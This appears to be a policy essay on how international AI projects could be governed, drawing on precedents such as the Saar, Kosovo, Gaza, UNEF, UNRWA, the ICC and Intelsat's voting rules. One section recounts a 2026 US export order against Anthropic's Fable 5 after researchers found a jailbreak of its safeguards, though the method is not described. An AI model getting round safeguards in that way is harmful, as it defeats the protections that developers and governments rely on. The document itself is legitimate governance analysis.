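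The High Representative's power depends on others carrying out his decisions. In 2023 Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, signed laws that rejected the authority of the High Representative, Christian Schmidt, and of Bosnia's Constitutional Court. Schmidt had already made it a crime to defy his decisions, and in 2025 Bosnia's state court barred Dodik from office for six years. Dodik lost his post, but Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN* relays the finding of the High Representative's office that he remained a central political figure. By then the office had an annual budget of close to six million euros and was about 700,000 short because some states had not paid.

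Schmidt then lost the support of the United States. On 12 May 2026 he told the Security Council that he would step down in June, and called this a personal decision (Aydogan, 2026, *UN's high representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina announces resignation*). 24 Chasa attributed his resignation to pressure from the Trump administration. At the same meeting, the American representative Tammy Bruce announced that the next High Representative would have far fewer powers and would hand responsibility to local politicians. Russia wanted to abolish the office at once, according to European Western Balkans' *Schmidt warns of Bosnia's "silent deconstruction"* (2026). Russia and China also argued that Schmidt had never held the office lawfully, because the Security Council had not confirmed him.

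At the end of October an American diplomat, Louis Crishock, was acting High Representative, and France was pressing for a permanent appointment. The Bonn powers had not changed, but nobody seemed likely to use them as freely as Ashdown did. This is important evidence against the idea that operational authority gradually becomes ultimate control, because an official who could dismiss a president depended heavily on a few foreign governments, and one of them could weaken him without any formal decision to revoke his powers.

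### Gaza's administration in waiting

Gaza is the most recent case and the one that least resembles a functioning government. On 17 November 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war between Israel and Hamas, and gave a new body, the Board of Peace, a mandate to oversee Gaza's transition until the end of 2027. It also authorised an International Stabilization Force.

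Trump chairs the Board. In January 2026 the White House named Nickolay Mladenov, a former UN envoy, as the Board's High Representative for Gaza and Jasper Jeffers, an American general, as commander of the force. Hashem reported in *US unveils Gaza governance committee under Trump peace plan* that a Palestinian committee of technical experts would work under them, running public services and rebuilding civil institutions. Ali Shaath, an engineer, chairs the committee. Gershon Baskin, a former negotiator interviewed in The Media Line's *'Trump's Attempt To Replace the UN'*, thought that the United States made the final decision on the committee's membership, although Israel and several Arab governments had vetted the names.

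This gives the United States most of the political control over the Board. Under the plan, the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, may take over once it has completed reforms (Malvisi 2026, *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?*).

But the Board governs almost nothing inside Gaza. In early December 2026, Israel occupied about two-thirds of the territory, and Hamas controlled the remaining third, where most of the two million people live, according to The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*. The Palestinian committee was still working from outside Gaza more than ten months after its creation. A Hamas spokesman offered to hand over all areas of government to the committee, according to Xinhua's *Hamas accuses "Board of Peace" of failing to bring technocratic committee* (2026),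 but nobody can test that offer until the committee enters Gaza.

In November, the Board reported about $17 billion in pledges, of which it had used $280 million (less than 2%) for preparations, according to The National's *Israel and Hamas failing to meet Gaza ceasefire commitments* (2026). The Board blamed both sides for the delays. Hamas held up the plan for the first part of the year, but in July it accepted a timetable for giving up its weapons. Israel rejected that timetable and then refused the approvals that the committee, the force and a new Palestinian police service needed to start work.

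The Board's main leverage was a threat to leave. In November Mladenov warned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a letter that the Board would hand back its mandate if Israel kept blocking it, according to three unnamed sources quoted in Magid's *Board of Peace warns PM it will return Gaza mandate*. Responsibility for feeding and housing Gaza's population would then have fallen on Israel, Hamas, the Palestinian Authority or the UN. The United States was also pressing Netanyahu, so it is hard to know how much the letter mattered.

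On 29 November the Israeli cabinet agreed to let in a small part of the force. Jeffers said on 3 December that up to 500 soldiers would go within sixty days to Rafah, in the Israeli-controlled part of southern Gaza. Israel allowed them only "one defined mission", to disarm Hamas, according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*. The Security Council had also assigned the force to secure the borders, protect aid and train police.

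Israel's condition does not fit the Board's own plan very well. Hamas is supposed to hand its weapons to the Palestinian committee, and the foreign soldiers have only a minor part in this, as Berman points out in *Chief of international Gaza force says 500 troops to deploy to Rafah*. Israel had admitted the force to disarm Hamas but had still not given the committee permission to enter.

International officials in the Saar, Kosovo and Bosnia governed before any dispute arose about when they should leave, while in Gaza the dispute is about whether they can start. A Security Council mandate gave the Board a legal claim to oversee the territory, but the soldiers at the crossings are Israeli. Neither Israel nor Hamas could revoke the mandate, but each made it useless for months.

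### Who has to find the votes

These mandates differ in what happens if the Security Council does not act, and so in what a veto can do. The Kosovo mandate continues until the Council ends it, so any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its termination. The Gaza mandate lapses at the end of 2027 unless the Council renews it, so any permanent member will be able to end it then by vetoing the renewal.

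Bosnia has had an example of the second kind since 2004. The UN Security Council authorises a European Union military force there for a year at a time, and renewed it unanimously in October 2026. Russia has never vetoed a renewal, but a yearly vote lets any state with a veto demand concessions. In 2021 Russia agreed to a renewal only after the other members removed the references to the High Representative from the resolution.

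An expiry rule with several vetoes can be quite fragile. Suppose each of the five permanent members has a 2% chance, in any given year, of wanting to stop a mandate badly enough to veto its renewal. If these chances are independent, the mandate survives ten annual renewals with probability

$$0.98^{5 \times 10} \approx 0.36.$$

A mandate that continues by default is instead hard to end, because all five members have to accept the same decision at the same time, or at least abstain. The number is only an illustration, since allies tend to agree and states trade favours, so the real chances are not independent. But it helps explain why negotiators who fear losing control ask for an expiry date, while those who fear a gap in government ask for a mandate without one.

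A third option is to close the international body once certain conditions are met, but Bosnia's experience with this is discouraging. The parties have to agree on whether the conditions have been met, and someone usually gains if they are not. The Saar's fixed date avoided that problem but left no room to reconsider when Germany's government changed.

### From territory to AI

Negotiators could use the same rules for an AI project, though they would probably want different ones for different activities. The project's authority to train a larger model could expire every year unless the members renewed it. Failing to renew it would be safe, since no new model would exist. The project's duty to guard existing model weights should continue until the members agreed on a replacement, because a lapse would leave nobody responsible for dangerous files. Gaza could face a similar gap. If the Board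 gave up its mandate, two million people would still need food and shelter, and it is unclear who would provide them.

Setting conditions for closing the body would also create a conflict of interest. If states agreed to end MAGIC's monopoly on the most advanced AI training once AI was safe, someone would have to decide when that condition was met. MAGIC's own scientists would know the most about it, but they would lose their jobs, or at least their special position, if AI was judged safe. The High Representative has a milder form of this conflict, since his office reports on whether Bosnia has met the conditions for the office to close.

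The split between title and control could also reappear in an AI project if a treaty made the member states joint owners of the chips and weights but gave the project only a right to use them. Kosovo's history suggests that ownership would help the states negotiate but would not be enough to get the chips and weights back. Serbia's title, together with Russia's veto, has helped keep Kosovo out of the UN, but it has not put Serbia in charge of Kosovo's government.

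Unlike territory, model weights can be copied. When Germany took over the Saar in March 1935, the League's commission no longer had it, but an AI project could hand over its weights and keep a copy. The members would therefore need a way to confirm that the project had deleted everything, which is much harder than confirming that a governor has left. An advantage of copying is that the members could give the weights to more than one successor, if they accepted the risk of spreading the technology.

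Territory also stays in one place. Serbia, NATO and Kosovo's leaders always knew where Kosovo was and which roads led to it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a connection that carries ten gigabits a second could send it to another country in about 13 minutes:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{10} \text{ bits per second}} = 800 \text{ seconds}.$$

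Kosovo and Gaza are therefore a better guide to controlling data centres, which take months or years to move, than to controlling model weights.

The largest difference between a territory and an AI project is probably that a territory has a population. The Saarlanders could vote to end the League's rule, and the Kosovo Albanians could stop treating the UN as their government. Both had a claim to decide their own future, separate from the claims of the states around them. They also had practical power, because an administration can't do much if the police, teachers and tax collectors stop cooperating. A data centre has no such population. Its staff could refuse to work, but there would be far fewer of them, and an AI project might be able to automate many of their jobs.

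An AI project is easier to justify than foreign rule in one respect. Wilde objects that foreign rule puts outsiders in charge of people who have a right to govern themselves, and nobody has a right of self-determination over model weights. States could therefore keep permanent authority over the project without denying a people its independence. But they would lose a check that helped end two of these administrations, because the people affected by the project's models would live all over the world, many of them in countries with no seat on its board.

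## Whether the host state can seize or switch off the facilities

An international AI project would have little more than a treaty and some security guards to protect its data centres from the host state. Switching off a data centre takes little skill, but a state that wanted to use one it had seized would need the passwords and people who knew how to run the machines.

### What the law protects

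The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in 1946, makes UN premises *inviolable*, meaning a state's officials may not enter them without the UN's permission. It also protects UN property "wherever located and by whomsoever held" from search, confiscation and other interference. Similar wording would help an AI body that rented computers, because the body would own the model weights but not the machines. National courts also cannot hear most claims against the UN unless it agrees.

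A *headquarters agreement* between an organisation and its host fills in the details for a particular site. Under the 1947 agreement between the United States and the UN, American officials need the Secretary-General's consent to enter the headquarters in New York, though American law mostly still applies inside. The United States also promised to use its powers to help the site get electricity and water on fair terms, and in a shortage it must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of its own essential agencies. An AI project would need this promise more than the UN does, because a generator can power an office building but not a five-gigawatt data centre.

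The sites of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, are inviolable in both Switzerland and France, but the laboratory depends on the French grid for most of its electricity. During the 2022 energy crisis, it shut down its accelerators two weeks early after its French supplier, EDF, asked it to use less power. Nobody broke a treaty, and CERN would have been in a weak position if it had refused.

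If the UN and a member state disagree about the 1946 convention, the UN can ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Both sides have agreed to treat that opinion as decisive, but the Court has no police to enforce it at the site.

### Egypt sends the peacekeepers home

In November 1956 the UN sent a force called UNEF to separate Egyptian and Israeli troops after the Suez war. Israel refused to have UN soldiers on its side of the line, so the force depended on Egypt's consent. The Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, persuaded President Nasser to promise that Egypt would act in good faith when it used its sovereign rights over the force. In a private memorandum the next year, Hammarskjöld argued that this promise barred Egypt from expelling the force before it finished its task.

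On 16 May 1967 an Egyptian officer handed UNEF's commander a letter asking him to withdraw his men from the border. Egyptian troops began taking over UN observation posts the next day, and on 18 May Egypt formally asked the whole force to leave. Hammarskjöld's successor, U Thant, agreed that evening. He had about 3,400 lightly armed soldiers, and two of the main contributing states, India and Yugoslavia, had told him they would respect Egypt's wishes. He also rejected Hammarskjöld's memorandum as a guide, because Egypt had never agreed to it. Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships a few days later, and war broke out on 5 June while some of the peacekeepers were still in Egypt.

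Many people blamed U Thant for giving in so quickly. He might have gained a few days by taking the matter to the General Assembly, but it's hard to see how the force could have stayed once Egyptian soldiers were in its posts and its contributors wanted to leave.

UNEF's mandate came from the General Assembly, which cannot impose a force on a state. The Security Council can do so under Chapter VII of the Charter, but even a mission with a Council mandate may depend on the host state for fuel. In December 2007 Eritrea stopped supplying diesel to a UN mission that the Council had sent to watch its border with Ethiopia. The mission had to pull out of Eritrea within months, and the Council closed it in July 2008. A host state could similarly shut down an AI project without storming its buildings. If it cut off the electricity, the project could run only as long as its backup generators did.

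### The UNRWA compound in East Jerusalem

A more direct attack on the UN's legal protection has taken place in East Jerusalem, where UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had its headquarters. Israel accuses UNRWA staff of taking part in Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack. A UN investigation concluded that nine of the 19 employees it examined may have been involved, according to World Israel News' *Israel seizes control of UNRWA compound in Jerusalem* (2026), an account sympathetic to the Israeli government. UNRWA dismissed several people but said Israel had not provided evidence for all its allegations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Israel to establish defence offices in former UNRWA compound* (2026).

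In October 2024 the Israeli parliament voted by 92 to 10 to ban UNRWA from operating on territory that Israel regards as its own. The law took effect on 30 January 2025, and the agency stopped using the compound.

The case then reached the International Court of Justice (2025), which advised on 22 October 2025, by ten votes to one, that Israel must respect the inviolability of UN premises, expressly including UNRWA's, and the immunity of UN property from any form of interference. The General Assembly had asked only what Israel's obligations were, so the Court did not address the consequences of breaking them, according to a UN summary (2025). Israel's foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" the opinion, according to UN News' *Israel is obliged to let aid flow into Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2025).

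Israeli officials entered the compound on 8 December. In a letter dated 8 January 2026, which Middle East Eye (2026) obtained, Secretary-General Guterres called this a clear violation of the 1946 convention and hinted that he might take the dispute back to the Court. Israel demolished buildings in the compound later that month. Guterres condemned the demolition in a statement (UN, 2026) and insisted that the site was still UN premises.

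On 17 May the Israeli cabinet approved a military museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister on the site. Two days later, UN lawyers were still considering their response (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. considers response to Israeli move to build a military compound*, 2026). On 25 August, Israeli police and soldiers took over UNRWA's Qalandia Training Centre, north of the city. Israel claims that a Jewish land fund had owned the centre's site since 1937 and that UNRWA never had a right to it (Demir, *Israel seizes UNRWA training center in occupied East Jerusalem*, 2026).

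The UN and most states regard East Jerusalem as occupied territory over which Israel is not the lawful sovereign. But Israeli police control the streets, and that was enough to evict UNRWA. The Court's opinion increased the diplomatic damage to Israel but did not stop the demolition.

UNRWA is an unusual case, because few hosts are so hostile to a UN agency. It had also lost its largest donor when the United States stopped funding it in 2024, which left Israel with less to fear. An AI project might have more powerful supporters, but a government that seized its data centre would also gain more than the land Israel got from UNRWA. It would get some of the most valuable machinery in the world and possibly a model to run on it.

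### The Criminal Court's software suppliers

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and genocide. Its host, the Netherlands, supports it and has not interfered with its building. The court was vulnerable to the United States instead, because it bought its software and many of its other services from American companies.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court over its investigations of American and Israeli conduct, including its arrest warrant for Netanyahu. His administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, first. Americans and American companies may not provide services to someone under these sanctions, and a deliberate breach is a crime. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

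Khan lost his email while the rest of the court kept working. Many people took his disconnection to mean that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft says it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection. Its account leaves unclear who decided to disconnect him.

By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said he lost his accounts with several American companies and had trouble with European banks. The court also prepared for sanctions on the whole institution, which would have made it illegal for Microsoft to provide it with services. It paid staff several months in advance and decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

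An AI body could not replace its chips so easily. The chips it already had would keep working, but some would fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. If each fault had cost Meta a chip, the yearly loss would have been about

$$\frac{148}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 6\%.$$

This overstates the loss, since engineers can get many faulty chips working again. A ban on spare parts would therefore take several years to wear down a large data centre. A ban on the software and maintenance that the chips need could disrupt it sooner.

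### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of export controls, which took effect without anyone going to a data centre. The company had released both on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for cyber defence.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban on foreign nationals applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own employees. Gizmodo reports Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models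 stayed available.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses under American export law to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, deals with military intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

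Neither provision fits the order very well. The order covered all foreigners, while the first provision names particular countries. It's also doubtful whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. Someone who asks the model a question never receives its weights, and the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, though he wrote before the letter became public. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

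The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Several weaker models found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests. The company had a stake in the results, so they don't settle the matter, but the government published no evidence against them with its order.

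On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for government research.

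The US government kept leverage over Anthropic after lifting export controls on its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 that month after the government merely asked it to.

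This episode is strong evidence that a host state can control how a private laboratory uses its models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A letter of uncertain legality was enough, because Anthropic's offices, managers and bank accounts were within the government's reach. But the government did not take the weights or the chips, and it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Rozenshtein thought officials also had reason to settle quickly, since a long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI generally.

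### How an international body would differ from Anthropic

An international organisation might be able to ignore a letter from the US government invoking national export rules. Its treaty could exempt it from those rules, and its immunity would keep it out of American courts. But its suppliers would not have these protections, so if it rented computers from an American cloud company, the government could send the letter to that company instead. To avoid this, the organisation would have to own its machines, and even then it would depend on an outside electricity supplier.

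The terms of the June order would also harm an international body more than they harmed Anthropic, whose American employees could go on working with the models. A project with engineers from thirty countries would lose most of its staff if its American site had to exclude foreigners, so the members would need an exemption for staff as well as the organisation.

Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise is useful to an organisation that fears a long dispute, but Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to act on the order it received. A company that received a similar order would probably have to shut down first and challenge it afterwards.

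### Where the chips are

The choice of hosts is currently small. A 2025 Epoch AI study of about 500 AI supercomputers found that, as of March that year, the United States had about 75% of their combined computing power, China had about 15%, and all other countries shared the remaining 10%. Epoch estimated that its list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners had good reason not to disclose their machines. The shares have probably shifted since then, partly because of large projects in the Gulf states, so the figures are a better guide to which countries lead than to the size of their lead.

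Suppose that the members of a joint project wanted no single host to have more than a third of its chips, and that China stayed out. The other countries would then have to supply two-thirds of the total. On Epoch's figures they have 10% of the world's capacity between them, so the project's share $x$ could be at most

$$\tfrac{2}{3}x = 10\%, \qquad x = 15\%.$$

American companies outside the project could still have 70% of the world's capacity. The members could build new data centres elsewhere, but this would take years and require chips that the United States has to agree to export. So at the start they would have to choose between a large project that one state could switch off and a smaller one that was harder to stop.

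If an American company owns a data centre in Norway, Norway can send in the police, and the United States can give orders to the company's head office. Moving a project's chips to Norway would reduce American control only if it also changed who owned them.

### The atomic plan of 1946

Governments have considered spreading dangerous facilities among several states before. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the deputy head of the US State Department, released a report on controlling atomic energy. A group of advisers wrote most of it. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

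The *Acheson–Lilienthal report* argued that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Nations could do safer work under licence. Any dangerous plant built by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to judge intent. MAGIC's monopoly on large training runs relies on the same reasoning.

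The advisers knew that a country might seize the plants on its soil. At the time the United States had all of the large ones, so they wanted the international authority to build others around the world until there was a "strategic balance". A government that seized a plant would give other countries a clear warning, and it would still have to turn the material into weapons. Its rivals would also have similar plants of their own to fall back on. The advisers wanted to make sure that seizing plants would not give a state a decisive lead, because they did not expect the plants' legal status to stop a determined state.

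Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. The *Baruch Plan* added punishments for violators and barred states from using a veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and discuss controls afterwards.

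Neither side would take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to an authority with a Western majority while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether anyone else was building them. Stalin had already given his bomb programme top priority, and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any version. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

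An AI treaty would raise the same problem of who moves first. The United States would have to send chips to data centres abroad before it knew whether the treaty would last. Until it sent them, the other members would be relying on a project that the United States could switch off.

Spreading the sites also works less well for AI because seized weights may be usable at once. Suppose a project has four data centres in four countries, each with a full copy of the model, and each host has a 5% chance of seizing its site over ten years, independently of the others. The chance that the project loses every site is tiny, at $0.05^4$, or about 6 in a million. But the chance that at least one government gets the weights is

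$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%,$$

compared with 5% for a single site. Four sites therefore protect the project from being shut down while making theft by a host almost four times as likely. The project could reduce the second risk by storing the weights in encrypted form, perhaps with divided keys, or by keeping full copies at only one or two sites.

### Bostrom's barriers to expropriation

Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, also wants to spread AI facilities among states, but he would have companies own them. People and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI companies, probably based in the United States. He thinks this would be quicker to arrange than a treaty organisation, and that ordinary property law may prove more robust than rules written specially for AGI.

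Bostrom's main fear about the host is *expropriation*, a government's seizure of a company's property. To discourage it, he suggests methods that oil and mining firms use in unstable countries, such as placing intellectual property in overseas holding companies. The American government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. The company would also put data centres, and perhaps copies of its model weights, in several countries, because the United States might not attempt a seizure if it knew it could not capture everything. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could seize the sites on their own soil or act together to shut down the American ones remotely.

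Bostrom also puts a lot of weight on self-interest. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would lose money if their government confiscated the company, so they would lobby against it. This is an advantage over a purely intergovernmental project, which has no American shareholders to lobby for it. But Bostrom admits that an AGI company could be a tempting target for confiscation, because it might make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. If officials believed that the company's models could determine the outcome of a war, the shareholders' losses would probably not stop them for long.

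None of this would have prevented the order against Fable 5. Bostrom's plan leaves the host free to regulate, and expressly lets the American government block unsafe products or halt the development of more advanced models until they meet its standards. A company with half its data centres abroad would have received the same letter and would very likely have obeyed it. Regulation can also come close to expropriation. A government that refused a licence indefinitely would leave the shareholders with their property but take away most of its value.

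Dispersing the facilities makes them harder to secure, so Bostrom recommends it only as far as security allows. He also worries that spies could be very hard to stop at an international laboratory modelled on CERN, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. Immunity that kept the host state's police out of the building would also keep out its counter-intelligence officers, who might be best able to catch spies.

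### Data embassies

A few states have already made legal arrangements to keep machines in other countries. Estonia suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and has reason to fear a Russian invasion, so it wanted copies of its most important records abroad. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep them in a data centre there, usually called a *data embassy*. The copies, which include the land and population registers, would let the government carry on if it lost its own machines or even its territory.

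It isn't clear that the diplomatic law protecting embassies also covers a room of servers. Estonia and Luxembourg therefore wrote a separate treaty that makes Estonia's server room in Luxembourg inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign states and companies run data centres in the country under foreign law. In a "private hub", a guest government would have a data centre to itself, with privileges set out in a treaty. In an "extended hub", a company would run the site under the guest state's law. In a "virtual hub", a provider in Saudi Arabia would store customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had approved.

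An international AI body could adapt this arrangement to place its machines where land and energy are cheap, under rules its members had agreed. The legal drafting would be fairly easy. But the Estonian case is a weak test of how a host would behave under pressure, because Luxembourg has no use for Estonia's land register and Estonia still has the originals at home. A host with frontier chips and model weights on its territory would be much more tempted to seize them.

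Luxembourg also has a strong commercial reason to keep its promise, since much of its economy depends on managing other people's money. If it entered Estonia's server room, banks and governments with no connection to Estonia would start to doubt that their own property in Luxembourg was safe. Saudi Arabia would have a similar reason if many states kept machines there, but a weaker one if an AI project were the only important foreign facility it hosted.

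## Whether votes, divided keys and shutdown switches can keep control shared

Governments could divide control of an AI project before it starts, so that no member could take it over later. They might require one another's votes for big decisions, keys to unlock the models, or consent to keep the machines running. The most detailed plan of this kind is Forethought's, which takes its voting rules largely from Intelsat, an organisation that once ran a global network of communications satellites.

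### An American company under an international board

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that founded Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have paid for and built the system alone. It sought partners because it wanted a Cold War propaganda victory, and imposing a system on other countries was unlikely to win one.

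A committee of the members was in charge, and COMSAT managed the satellites for it. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required COMSAT to follow the committee's general policies and any specific decisions. But COMSAT also represented the United States on the committee, so it cast the largest vote on the body that supervised it.

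Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, enough to win an ordinary vote alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, contracts, launches and COMSAT's fee, needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support on top of the largest member's vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so even with their support the United States needed some European votes.

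If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra support needed fell to 8.5 points for some of these matters, such as particular contracts and launches. The three non-European allies could then supply it, and a united Europe could not block the programme forever. Members who joined later could have at most 17% of the votes in total. The founders' shares shrank to make room for them, but according to Forethought the American share could never fall below 50.5%. (These figures don't quite fit together, since taking 17% off a share of 60.1% leaves 49.9%. Other histories put the starting share at 61%, which leaves 50.6%.)

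The allies therefore had a real say in the big choices, although in practice the members made most decisions unanimously. The allies had much less physical control, because the United States was the only member with rockets that could launch the satellites.

### How the United States gave up its majority

The interim agreement committed the members to negotiate permanent terms, with a target date of January 1970. It had no expiry date, so the old terms would continue until the new ones took effect. The new terms needed the approval of two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the shares. The United States could have kept its majority for years by refusing to sign.

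It signed anyway, and the permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no member of the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all the governors except three, whatever their votes.

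With 40% of the vote, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority. But the rest of the board could overrule it if only two other governors sided with it. COMSAT also lost its position as manager, though it kept the technical work under a contract until early 1979, when Intelsat's own staff took over.

Forethought finds that American negotiators expected to lose influence and accepted this in exchange for a quick agreement and control over the early choices, especially the choice of satellites that could serve developing countries. This is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes give up a majority it could have kept. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that a government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make the same bargain.

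Under the AI project Forethought proposes, the founders would have to replace their interim terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If AI progress sped up as much as Forethought thinks it might, the project, or whichever state controlled it, could stop needing anyone else's agreement within those five years.

### Getting its way with 22% of the votes

By 1999 the American share of Intelsat had fallen to 22%, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005). The United States could still change the organisation's course, because it controlled access to the largest market.

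In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed private satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. All 108 other Intelsat members backed a resolution urging governments not to take part in such systems between the United States and Europe. American regulators authorised one anyway, and PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. Intelsat's treaty required members to consult it about rival systems that might do it serious economic harm, but Katkin thinks Intelsat probably could not enforce an objection.

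In March 2000 Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to become a private company by set deadlines or lose access to the American market for most of its services. Intelsat's members had already agreed in principle to privatise it the year before, and its own director general had complained that decisions took too long when 143 governments and their telecoms companies had to negotiate them.

All 144 member governments approved the plan in November 2000, as SpaceDaily (2000) reported, and the satellites passed to a private company on 18 July 2001. Private investors bought that company for $5 billion in 2005. The treaty organisation, now called ITSO, still has 149 member states but owns no satellites. It monitors whether the satellites' owner meets its public service obligations. Since July 2025 the owner has been the satellite operator SES, according to ITSO (2026).

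The United States kept much of its influence in Intelsat even after it lost almost two-thirds of its voting share. The developing countries that depended on Intelsat had one vote each in its assembly, but they had no satellites of their own and no market comparable to the American one that they could withhold. In an AI project, a member that made the chips or bought most of the services might have similar influence regardless of how the treaty divided the votes.

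### Who would have the votes in Forethought's AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a treaty in plain English for an "Intelsat for AGI". The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract one or more companies to develop AGI, and members could train other models above $10^{27}$ FLOP only with the project's approval. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

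Votes would follow *equity*, or ownership shares in the project. The United States would get 52% and the other eight founders would share 15%, a little under 2% each on average. Countries in good standing, those that had stopped training frontier models and had not attacked members, would share 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

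The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block one but would need nearly 15 more percentage points to pass one. All nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision. If one of the smaller founders refused, the rest would probably need votes from outside the group.

But only countries can vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, their shares would carry no votes, and the remaining shares would add up to 77 points. The American share of those votes would be

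$$\frac{52}{77} \approx 67.5\%,$$

which is more than two-thirds. The same thing would happen at the very beginning, before the project had sold any of the 23%, if only shares that somebody owned counted towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing would carry votes, because Forethought lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership.

| Shares that carry votes | Total voting points | US share of the votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
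|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52% | No |
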